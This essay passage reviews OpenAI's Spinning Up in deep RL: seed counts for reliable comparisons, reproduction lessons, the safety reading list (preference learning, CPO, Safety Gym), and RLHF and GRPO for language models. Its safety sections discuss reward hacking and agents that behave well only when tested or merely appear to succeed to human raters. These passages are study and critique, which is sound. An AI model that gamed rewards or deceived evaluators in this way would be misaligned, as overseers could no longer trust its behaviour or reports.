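Achiam recommends at least 3 random seeds for every experiment, and 10 or more to be thorough. He cites a figure from Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and randomly divided the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A statistical test gave p = 0.0016, so a difference this large should arise by chance only about once in 600 attempts.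 The same procedure on Hopper gave p = 0.18, which is not significant.

The essay also cites Henderson and colleagues, but their paper adds no independent evidence on this point. It describes the same design and reports the same test statistic, −9.0916, and the two papers share several authors. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the figure shows only one of them, so the experiment proves that five seeds can mislead but not how often they do.

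Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a difference between identical algorithms. They first compared two copies of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, with five seeds each, and got p = 0.031, which most researchers would accept as a real difference. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and counted how often a test found a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, found one slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs, found one about 10% of the time.

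Missing a real difference is the more common problem. Colas and his co-authors compared DDPG with two kinds of exploration noise. Over five seeds the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's test found no significant difference. The test divides the gap between the averages by a measure of noise:

t = (x̄₂ − x̄₁) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (1,341 and 990), and N is the number of seeds. With five seeds, t is 1.9, below the threshold of about 2.3. With ten seeds and the same gap and spread, t would be 2.6, above the threshold of about 2.1. The researchers calculated that a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of this size, and a test with ten had a 19% chance. When they used ten seeds, the test detected the difference.

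A year later, the same team used Spinning Up's own code to train SAC and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah, for *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). SAC was better by nearly one standard deviation. A researcher would need 10 to 15 seeds per algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting that gap in the averages. In the team's simulations with other distributions, a gap of about this size required closer to 20, so ten seeds is at the low end. The result also partly settles which algorithm is better, at least on this task and with this code.

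Three seeds are too few to rank similar methods. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe RL, used 20 seeds on eight tasks and found that the first three did not establish the order of the methods. On average, the uncertainty fell from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five, and on most tasks further seeds helped much less. But on two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results by chance, and the next 17 gave different ones.

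Averages are especially unreliable when runs either succeed or fail. One algorithm in *RLDISCOVER* learned to drive a weak car up a hill. Each run scored about −130 if the car reached the top and exactly −200 if it failed. The first three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of them failed, while a later ten averaged −144.9 because only two failed. If the true failure rate is 20%, at least two of three runs will fail about one time in ten.

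The number of seeds needed also depends on the claim. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory, and its three pilot seeds could have supported only claims of a gap of 20 percentage points or more. A researcher would need 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the task at all, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. More seeds may not help with claims about new maps, because the uncertainty there comes from having too few maps.

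Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that comparing median scores reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs. Most published results on this benchmark came from three or five runs. The researchers don't ask everyone to do 100, which can be more than most teams can manage, since even five runs on the full set of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days of GPU time. They recommend reporting a range instead of a single score, and replacing the median with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all the scores.

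Agarwal and colleagues calculate the range with a bootstrap. This only partly conflicts with Colas and colleagues' advice against bootstrap tests with so few seeds, because five runs on 26 games provide 130 scores to resample, compared with only five on a single task. Agarwal and colleagues still acknowledge that their ranges are too narrow with three runs.

Achiam's recommendation of ten seeds has therefore held up well for large differences on a single task, but his minimum of three has not. Islam and colleagues had already advised more than five. Three seeds may be enough to notice that a program is broken, which is how the exercises use them. Some researchers still use fewer than three. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, bases every main result on a single seed, though it discloses this and adds some experiments with two.

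### Eight months on one paper

Achiam's references include *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Matthew Rahtz's account of his experience reproducing OpenAI and DeepMind's work on learning a reward function from human preferences. He expected the side project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic. It took eight, partly because other things in his life got in the way.

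Rahtz spent most of his working time debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing the first version. One bug took a couple of months to find. He had forgotten to normalize the images in one of two training loops, and there was also a problem with the scale of the rewards. The network that predicted people's preferences still had good accuracy, so the obvious check didn't reveal the problem. He found the cause almost by accident, after noticing a small inconsistency.

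Rahtz's experience supports Achiam's advice to suspect a bug and measure everything, and adds a lesson about slow experiments. Trying the first idea that comes to mind takes little time when a run lasts seconds, but the same habit can waste a week when a run lasts ten hours. Rahtz became more productive when he ran fewer experiments and thought for longer before each one, even if that meant several days without starting a run. He also kept a detailed log, and before each launch he asked himself how surprised he would be if the run failed.

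He paid about $850 for cloud computing and also used his university's machines for free. Seeds were a large part of the cost. Near the end, he ran three copies of a job that had worked before, training a dot to move to the centre of a square, and only one succeeded. He estimated that training an agent to play Pong cost $5 per run, or $15 for three seeds. At that price, Achiam's ten seeds would cost $50 per idea, which may be why he set the minimum so low.

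### Is it still worth writing algorithms from scratch?

When Achiam wrote the essay, a student who wanted a short PPO program had to write it or adapt someone else's. An AI system can now write one on request, so students need a better reason to spend hours writing one by hand.

Rahtz had doubts even in 2018. His engineering improved a lot over the eight months, but his research ability, which he had wanted to improve, did not. He concluded that the harder part of research is finding ideas that are both interesting and practical, and he thought that reading influential papers and writing critical summaries of them might have helped more with that. Someone who wants both skills could extend a paper that comes with clean code. If AI systems do more of the engineering, his argument for practising research directly becomes stronger. *RLDISCOVER* suggests that they can also do some of what Achiam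 recommends as a first research project. On the hill-climbing task, the standard algorithm failed with all ten seeds, while the system's modified version succeeded with eight.

The best argument for writing code by hand is that someone still has to notice when a program is wrong. Achiam points out that some bugs are visible only to a reader who knows what every line should do. This applies whoever wrote the code, since code from an AI system can fail as silently as a student's.

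Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models with RL on one or a few GPUs, is more sceptical that such practice is enough. He calls Spinning Up and the other classics "necessary and not sufficient", though he still regards the techniques they teach as the basis of current methods. Books that build a method from scratch present an idealized version, he writes, while real projects fail in ways that such books don't cover. In one of his own runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

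The LessWrong writer's DQN project took at least 19 hours, mostly spent on the parts around the learning algorithm. The writer had to extract images from the cart-pole task, rewrite a replay buffer that stored every frame eight times, and abandon an attempt to install Atari software that Gym already provided. This suggests a compromise in which a student could reasonably leave such work to an AI system and write the loss functions and updates by hand, much as in the package's TD3 exercise. That would probably preserve most of the benefit and take much less time. Testing this properly, rather than relying on the experiences of Rahtz and the LessWrong writer, would mean giving two groups of students a program with a hidden bug after only one group had written the algorithm themselves.

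### Does the advice suit safety researchers?

OpenAI presented the course as a way into AI safety, but Achiam mentions safety in the essay only when he links to a guide at the end, *ML Engineering for AI Safety & Robustness*. None of the eight research topics he suggests is about safety. He judges a new method by whether it outperforms the best existing one, while safety researchers often ask a different question, such as whether an agent with a high score is doing what its designer wanted.

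Some of Achiam's advice applies well to safety research. Rahtz needed the habits Achiam recommends when he was reproducing a safety method. Watching videos of an agent can reveal that it earns its reward in the wrong way. Fair comparisons matter as much for safety methods as for other methods, because a weak baseline can make an ineffective safeguard look useful.

The advice to write every algorithm from scratch is less suited to safety projects. Rahtz warns against writing the RL algorithm oneself when it is only one component of a larger system, because if the system fails, the researcher can't tell whether the fault is in the RL code or in the new part. Systems that learn from human preferences are an example. A safety researcher might therefore write PPO once to understand it, then use a tested version for the project.

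Achiam's project advice is also least detailed for his third frame, for which he gives no method and no estimate of time. Safety researchers may need this advice most, because many safety questions have no established benchmark and so belong to that frame.

His seed rule needs changing too, because he designed it for comparing typical performance, and safety researchers also care about rare failures. If one training run in ten produces an agent that behaves dangerously, a researcher would miss the problem 73% of the time with three seeds and 35% of the time with ten. The researcher would need 29 seeds for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

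## The reading list and its safety papers

Students who follow Achiam's advice to look for a project in published papers can start with OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL*, a list of 105 entries under 13 headings. Most entries have a short note naming the algorithm or the contribution.

| Heading | Subject | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free RL | the families of DQN, PPO and DDPG, among others | 31 |
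| Exploration | finding new behaviour when rewards are rare or absent | 11 |
| Model-based RL | learning or using a model of the environment | 9 |
| Transfer and multitask RL | reusing skills across tasks | 8 |
| Reproducibility, analysis and critique | whether published results hold up | 7 |
| Safety | avoiding harmful behaviour | 6 |
| Imitation and inverse RL | learning from demonstrations | 6 |
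| Classic papers | theory and reviews, mostly from before deep RL | 6 |
| Memory | agents that use past observations | 5 |
| Scaling RL | training on many processors | 5 |
| Meta-RL | learning to learn new tasks quickly | 4 |
| RL in the real world | robots and commercial systems | 4 |
| Hierarchy | splitting long tasks into parts | 3 |

Safety papers make up less than 6% of the reading list. Adding the papers on imitation learning and inverse RL, which can help an agent work out what people want, would raise the share to 11%. That is still small for a course that OpenAI justified on the grounds of AI safety.

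Several of the six safety papers clearly require what the course teaches. One trains simulated robots with TRPO, another adds a constraint to TRPO, and a third modifies DDPG. This is a better test of the course as preparation for safety work than the proportion of safety papers on the list, because OpenAI claimed to teach the prerequisites. But the six papers contain most of what the package offers on how agents cause harm, so their small share does weaken OpenAI's promise to future safety researchers.

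The first of the six is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors. OpenAI recommends it as a starting point for research and adds, "We need to solve these!" It describes five problems:

- side effects, or damage to things that the agent's objective leaves out;
- reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend;
- scalable oversight, or supervising an agent when it is expensive to judge what it does;
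- safe exploration;
- distributional shift, in which an agent meets situations unlike those it trained on.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". This definition leaves out harm that a company foresaw and accepted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original paper's problems with real cases and looks for what such frameworks neglect.

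Of the other five papers on the list, one is about communicating the right objective and four are about safe exploration, which was Achiam's research area.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

It is hard to write a reward function for a backflip, but easy to recognise a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to replace the environment's reward. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chooses the better one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". Three processes run at the same time:

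1. The agent acts, and an RL algorithm trains its policy to maximize the rewards that a second neural network, the *reward model*, predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends them to the person.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

The reward model gives a number r̂ to each step. To predict which clip the person will prefer, the program adds up these numbers over each clip and applies the same softmax function that the cart-pole policy uses to choose between two pushes:

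P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / [ exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂) ]

The loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) − μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred)

If the person chooses clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they call it a tie, both are 0.5. The program discards "can't tell" answers. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2. The model then gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses clip 1, 1.31 if they choose clip 2, and 0.81 if they call it a tie.

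People sometimes press the wrong key, even when the clips differ greatly. If the totals differed by 10, one mistake would produce a loss of 10 and could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3. They also train several reward models on different samples of the answers and average their normalized predictions. The program shows people the pairs for which these models' predictions vary most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

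Any suitable RL algorithm can train on the predicted rewards. The researchers preferred policy-gradient methods because the reward model keeps changing, and used TRPO for simulated robots and A2C for Atari games. They kept standard settings except for TRPO's entropy bonus, which they adjusted so the agent would keep exploring as the reward changed. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because ending them early would have given the agent a clue about the task.

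On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method came close to ordinary RL with the true reward using only 700 comparisons. With 1,400 answers generated from the true reward, it did slightly better than ordinary RL. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent did better than ordinary RL on the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

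The researchers said the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari experiments, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a run. They estimated that 5,000 answers would take five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

The method also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. However, the researchers supplied the feedback themselves and could judge the result only by watching it. The human-feedback results on the standard tasks come from one run per task, fewer than Achiam's minimum of three seeds.

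In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. This happened because the agent was maximising a reward model that had learned only part of the goal. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

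### TRPO with a limit on cost

A designer who wants a robot to run fast without leaving a safe area could subtract a penalty from its reward for each step outside, but would have to choose the size of the penalty. Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot took a great many steps outside the safe area, while with a coefficient of 5 it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward.

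Their algorithm, CPO, keeps the two goals separate. At each step the environment gives a reward and a *cost*, for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The designer sets a limit d on the expected total cost, J_C. CPO then solves TRPO's problem with one more condition:

maximize L(θₖ, θ), subject to mean D_KL ≤ δ and

J_C(πₖ) + E[ (π_θ(a|s) / π_θₖ(a|s)) × A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

A_C is an advantage calculated from costs instead of rewards. The left-hand side estimates the new policy's cost from the old policy's data, much as L estimates the improvement in its return.

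CPO approximates the cost condition linearly, as TRPO does with L, and steps in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where b is the gradient of the cost and ν is the weight on avoiding cost. CPO recalculates ν for every update. If TRPO's step would stay within the cost limit, ν is zero and the two algorithms take the same step.

In the earlier example, TRPO raised the probability of pushing right from 0.70 to 0.76. Suppose each push to the right has a cost of 1, so the expected cost equals this probability, and the limit on expected cost is 0.72. CPO raises the score for "right" by only 0.095, compared with TRPO's 0.31, and the probability rises to about 0.72. If the limit were 0.60, the old policy would already exceed it, and no single step inside the trust region could bring the expected cost down to the limit. CPO would then reduce the cost as far as the region allows, regardless of the reward,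 which lowers the probability to 0.63.

The theory limits how far an update can exceed the cost limit:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 1,400 × ε. If the cost never exceeds 1 per step, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless once ε reaches about 0.07. As with TRPO, the evidence for the practical algorithm is mostly experimental. The researchers also added a safety margin by including the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state soon in the agent's cost.

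*Constrained Policy Optimization* tests CPO on running in a circle while staying inside a safe area narrower than the circle, and on collecting apples while avoiding bombs. The agents were a simple point-like robot, the four-legged robot and a humanoid. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every combination tested, with five seeds for the point robot and ten for the others. The main alternative was a *Lagrangian method*, which gradually raises the penalty while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. This method usually ended with a safe policy but exceeded the limit during training. On the circle task, the four-legged robot's costs jumped when it learned to run, because the penalty couldn't rise fast enough.

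CPO constrains only an average. A limit of 0.1 collisions per episode would allow one collision every ten episodes on average. That may be tolerable for a robot that bumps into boxes, but not for one that works beside people.

### Preventing individual accidents

The other three papers cover ways to prevent particular mistakes during training. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues add a safety layer to DDPG. When the policy picks an action that would lead to an unsafe state, the layer replaces it with the closest action it predicts to be safe. In a task where the agent steers a spaceship along a corridor, the layer intervened less often as training went on because the agent learned to avoid the walls itself. The protection depends on how accurate the layer's predictions are, which matters most when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state.

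In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent playing Atari games for four hours and block catastrophic actions. They then trained a model to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, this method prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning, whereas a standard RL agent failed because it forgot how to avoid them. But the researchers calculated that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in more complicated environments.

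Human labour is still a concern in robotics. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that combine RL with human help generally rely on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. In the paper's method, a second learning agent decides when and how to intervene, with a person as a backstop.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train one policy to attempt a task and another to return the robot to its starting position. The second policy's value function estimates how well it could return the robot from the current state. If the estimate suggests the robot is about to enter a state it can't leave, the program ends the attempt early. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the number of manual resets, and it could also reduce unsafe actions.

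In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published a year after Spinning Up, Ray, Achiam and Amodei objected to using reversibility as a general definition of safety. Reversibility is a good rule of thumb for some robots, but it rules out useful actions that can't be undone, such as a robot cook breaking an egg.

### Safety Gym and the reversal of CPO's result

The same paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in November 2019. Researchers had been testing safe-exploration methods on different tasks, which made the methods hard to compare. In Safety Gym, one of three robots has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The set has 18 environments with constraints and nine without, and the layout changes every episode so that the agent can't memorize a safe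 route.

Ray and colleagues measured the return, the cost per episode and the average cost per step over all of training. The last measure matters because an agent can cause many accidents while learning and still end up safe. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmarks evaluate only the final policy. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the average can hide instability, since a run with large swings in cost may have the same average as a steady one.

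The table shows their results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 environments with three seeds each. They scaled the figures so that ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
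| TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned a much higher return than the Lagrangian methods, but it exceeded the cost limit by a wide margin. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it, so CPO ranked below the kind of method it had beaten in 2017. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes this as "overturning a previous result in the field" but doesn't mention that Achiam had led the earlier work. Three seeds are few, but each average covers 54 runs, and the gap is probably too large to be luck.

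In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam attributes CPO's failure to meet the constraints on harder tasks to its approximation errors. He and his colleagues went back to the Lagrangian method and made its penalty react faster. The standard version responds to the accumulated excess cost, so it reacts late and then overshoots. Their *PID Lagrangian* method reduced the swings in cost by also taking account of the current excess and how quickly the cost is changing, as many industrial controllers do.

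The results also show that safe exploration was far from solved. Even the Lagrangian agents still incurred about a quarter of PPO's average cost during training, and their return was at least two-thirds lower than PPO's.

Ray and colleagues write that the PPO in their Safety Gym experiments is "based on Spinning Up in Deep RL" and, like the course's version, stops updates early. OpenAI released the code for these experiments as Safety Starter Agents. This directly links the course to safety research, but Achiam worked on both, so it is weak evidence of what other readers did with the package.

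*SafeRL-Kit* (2022) criticizes the code from the Safety Gym project for its tightly connected modules, outdated version of TensorFlow and dependence on on-policy algorithms that need tens of millions of steps. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) nevertheless builds on Safety Gym, SafeRL-Kit and Spinning Up.

A more basic objection is that someone still has to write the cost function. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to some kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm without breaking any constraint. Ray and colleagues reply that costs, like rewards, can be learned from human judgements. They also expect a learned rule such as "do not strike a person" to carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward for assembling one particular product. This is plausible, but they present it as a conjecture, and OpenAI listed combining constraints with human preferences as an unsolved problem.

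### What a reader in 2026 would miss

The safety papers on the list date from 2016 to 2018. OpenAI included one paper from 2019, on model-based RL, but not the Safety Gym paper. Students who rely on the list will learn about CPO's success without learning that its inventor later found simpler methods more reliable. Adding the Safety Gym paper would have corrected this and taught students the risk of testing a new method on only a few tasks.

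The list covers reward hacking through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the endless rallies in Pong, but only as a problem for RL agents in general. A reader in 2026 would also want to see how it arises in language models, which may learn to satisfy an automatic grader without answering the question correctly. In Verma's run, for example, reward rose while accuracy fell.

The list also has no section on *interpretability*, the study of a neural network's internal calculations to find out what it has learned. The methods in the safety section mainly assess an agent's behaviour, through video clips, cost functions or human intervention. That may be enough to stop a robot bumping into vases, but it can't reveal why an agent behaved safely or whether it would behave safely in a new situation.

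This matters most for deceptive behaviour, which also has no heading in the reading list. An agent that behaved well only when it detected a test could have very few safety violations in Safety Gym and still be dangerous in use. Learning from preferences might even encourage deception, because the person rewards what the clip appears to show. If a robot hand merely looks, from the camera's angle, as if it is grasping an object, the person may prefer that clip to one of a hand that tried to grasp the object and missed.

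## What carries over to training language models

OpenAI justified the course partly by predicting that deep RL would play a central role in powerful AI. For several years that prediction looked doubtful, because the most capable systems of the early 2020s were large language models, which got most of their ability from *pretraining*. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, with no agent, environment or reward.

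RL returned in two stages, starting with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward from comparisons and applies it to written answers. In 2020 an OpenAI team that included Dario Amodei and Daniel Ziegler, who had both taught at the Spinning Up workshop, used RLHF to train models to summarize text. In the second stage, from 2024, developers put much more effort into RL on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it had trained this way straight after pretraining, with no earlier training on examples of good answers.

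*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) says that RL has become "central to training large language models", which is close to what OpenAI had predicted. The paper reports that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the computation used for its pretraining. But it also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL computation between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and a similar jump between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4.

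RL on language models still depends on pretraining. A network with random parameters, choosing among 50,000 pieces of text, would produce a particular three-piece answer about once in 125 trillion attempts, and it would receive no reward until then. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, treat how to divide computing power between pretraining and RL as the practical question. They pretrained small language models on records of human chess games, trained them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total computing budget grew.

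Shen and colleagues also found that RL clearly raised the chance that a single attempt would solve a puzzle. In the larger models, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, so much of the gain probably came from choosing more reliably among solutions the model could already find. But on hard puzzles, RL also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, along with some wrong ones. Chess is a narrow test, and the 32% is not an estimate for commercial systems.

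OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is more direct evidence of how much RL matters. In August the company announced a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. These guidelines followed several incidents with misbehaving agents, including a July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They cover only RL training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

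The forecast has held up, but for a different kind of RL from the one in the course. Spinning Up's agents learn everything by trial and error, whereas a language model is trained on a large part of what people have written before RL begins. OpenAI's other premise, that safety methods have to be compatible with deep RL, has stronger support now than in 2018. It is less clear whether the same skills are needed, since many of the 2026 guidelines concern datasets, secure test environments and monitoring, which the course doesn't teach.

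### Text as states and actions

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process, and every term from the course has a counterpart:

| Term | Cart-pole | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | four numbers | the prompt and the text so far |
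| Action | a push to the left or right | the next token |
| Policy | a small network | the language model |
| Transition | the laws of mechanics | add the token to the text |
| Episode | one attempt at balancing | one finished answer |
| Reward | 1 per step | usually a single number at the end |

An episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches the length limit. Once the model has picked a token, the next state is certain, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and from the policy. Training still requires the log-derivative trick, because we can't differentiate through the discrete choice of a token.

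Some of the course's techniques stop mattering when the only reward comes at the last token. Reward-to-go, for example, equals the total return at every step. Discounting would seriously harm training, because with the package's default γ of 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would get credit for about 0.004% of the final reward. Liu and colleagues use the undiscounted return, and the derivation in their appendix is essentially the one in Spinning Up, including the proof that subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged.

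### The objective in RLHF

RLHF usually maximizes

J(π) = E[ R(q, o) ] − β D_KL( π(·|q) ‖ π_ref(·|q) )

where q is the prompt, o is the answer, and R is the score that a reward model gives the answer. The *reference model*, π_ref, is typically a copy of the language model from before RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term is the expected return from the course's first chapter. The second is the KL divergence from the TRPO and PPO chapters, used here to discourage the policy from moving far over the whole of training. TRPO and PPO compare the new policy with the one from just before the current update, so a policy that takes a thousand small, safe steps can still end up very far from where it began. Here the reference model stays fixed, so the penalty grows with the total distance.

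Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model gives an answer a score of 2. If the answer's log-probability is −40 under the current policy and −50 under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 times the difference of 10, or 1 point, which reduces the score to 1. A second answer with a score of 1.5 and the same probability under both models keeps its 1.5 points. Training therefore favors the second answer, although the reward model ranked it lower.

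The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the reference model's answers, and its scores become unreliable for very different text. A language model can exploit the reward model's errors, much as DDPG's policy exploits errors in its Q-function.

SAC's entropy bonus also appears in this objective, slightly disguised. Writing out the KL divergence gives

−β D_KL = βH(π) + βE[ log π_ref(o|q) ]

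The first part is an entropy bonus with temperature β. The second rewards the model for answers to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the added randomness from producing nonsense.

For the updates themselves, PPO treats every token as an action and maximizes

E[ Σ min( ratioₜ × Âₜ, clip(ratioₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âₜ ) ]

This is the 2017 paper's clipped objective, summed over the tokens in an answer. The advantage Âₜ commonly comes from a value network with Generalized Advantage Estimation. A developer using the full method may need four large networks at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

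When a program can check the answers, two of the four can be dropped. Liu and colleagues drop the reward model and the KL penalty, and give a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They argue that a fixed rule, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. Khatri and colleagues also leave out the penalty, in line with reports from other large training runs. The argument is sound, but a rule can be flawed from the start. Taken literally, this one would reward a response that listed ten candidate answers, one of which was right.

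### GRPO: an average in place of a value network

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, removes the value network as well. The program samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and computes

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers to a mathematics question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the program then applies PPO's clipped objective.

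The argument for subtracting a state-dependent baseline also justifies subtracting the mean. The prompt is the first state of the episode, and the average reward of several answers estimates its value. The course trains a network to estimate values because a robot can rarely return to the same state and try again, whereas a language model can start from the same prompt as often as the developer likes.

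The group average estimates only the value of the prompt, though, not of a partly written answer. If a model makes an arithmetic error but corrects it and ends with the right result, the tokens that contain the error also get +1. A good value network would give the text a lower value after the error and a higher one after the correction. GRPO needs many samples to average out this misplaced credit.

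A state baseline must not depend on the action, but the group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored. In the example, the three answers other than the first have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/3. Measured against that mean, the first answer's advantage before division is 2/3 instead of 1/2. Liu and colleagues show that the two advantages always differ by the same factor, G/(G − 1), which here is 4/3. Changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor, so using the group mean does no harm by itself.

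### Where dividing by the standard deviation goes wrong

The lemma behind state baselines justifies subtracting a baseline, but not dividing by a number that varies from prompt to prompt. Spinning Up's VPG code divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which mostly rescales the gradient, whereas GRPO divides by a different one for each prompt, which changes how much each prompt counts.

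Verma illustrates this with a group in which seven answers are right and one is wrong. The table compares it with an even split.

| Group of eight | Standard deviation | Advantages without division | Advantages in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 4 wrong | 0.50 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 7 right, 1 wrong | 0.33 | +0.125 and −0.875 | +0.38 and −2.65 |
| 8 right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Verma's conclusion that GRPO puts the most emphasis on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones is true of the single wrong answer in the 7–1 split, but it overstates the effect on the group. The absolute values of the eight GRPO advantages add up to 8 for the even split and 5.3 for the 7–1 split. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the totals would be 4 and 1.75. Division therefore brings the two totals proportionally closer, but the even split still has the larger one.

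*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the effect exactly for very large groups. Let p be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. The ordinary policy gradient raises the average of p over all prompts, while GRPO in effect raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. The slope of that function is

1 / √( p(1 − p) )

which is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 7.1 when p is 0.98. A small improvement on the easy prompt therefore counts 3.6 times as much as the same improvement on the contested one. A very hard prompt, with p at 0.02, gets the same extra weight. In groups of eight the ratio falls to about 1.4, because 85% of the groups for the easy prompt contain no wrong answer, and a group with identical rewards produces no update.

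Liu and colleagues found a second bias, related to answer length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer before averaging across answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so writing more softens the penalty for being wrong. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason and check its work. Liu and colleagues argue that part of the growth may come from the formula. They also found that the pretrained model DeepSeek started from already produced self-correcting phrases such as "wait".

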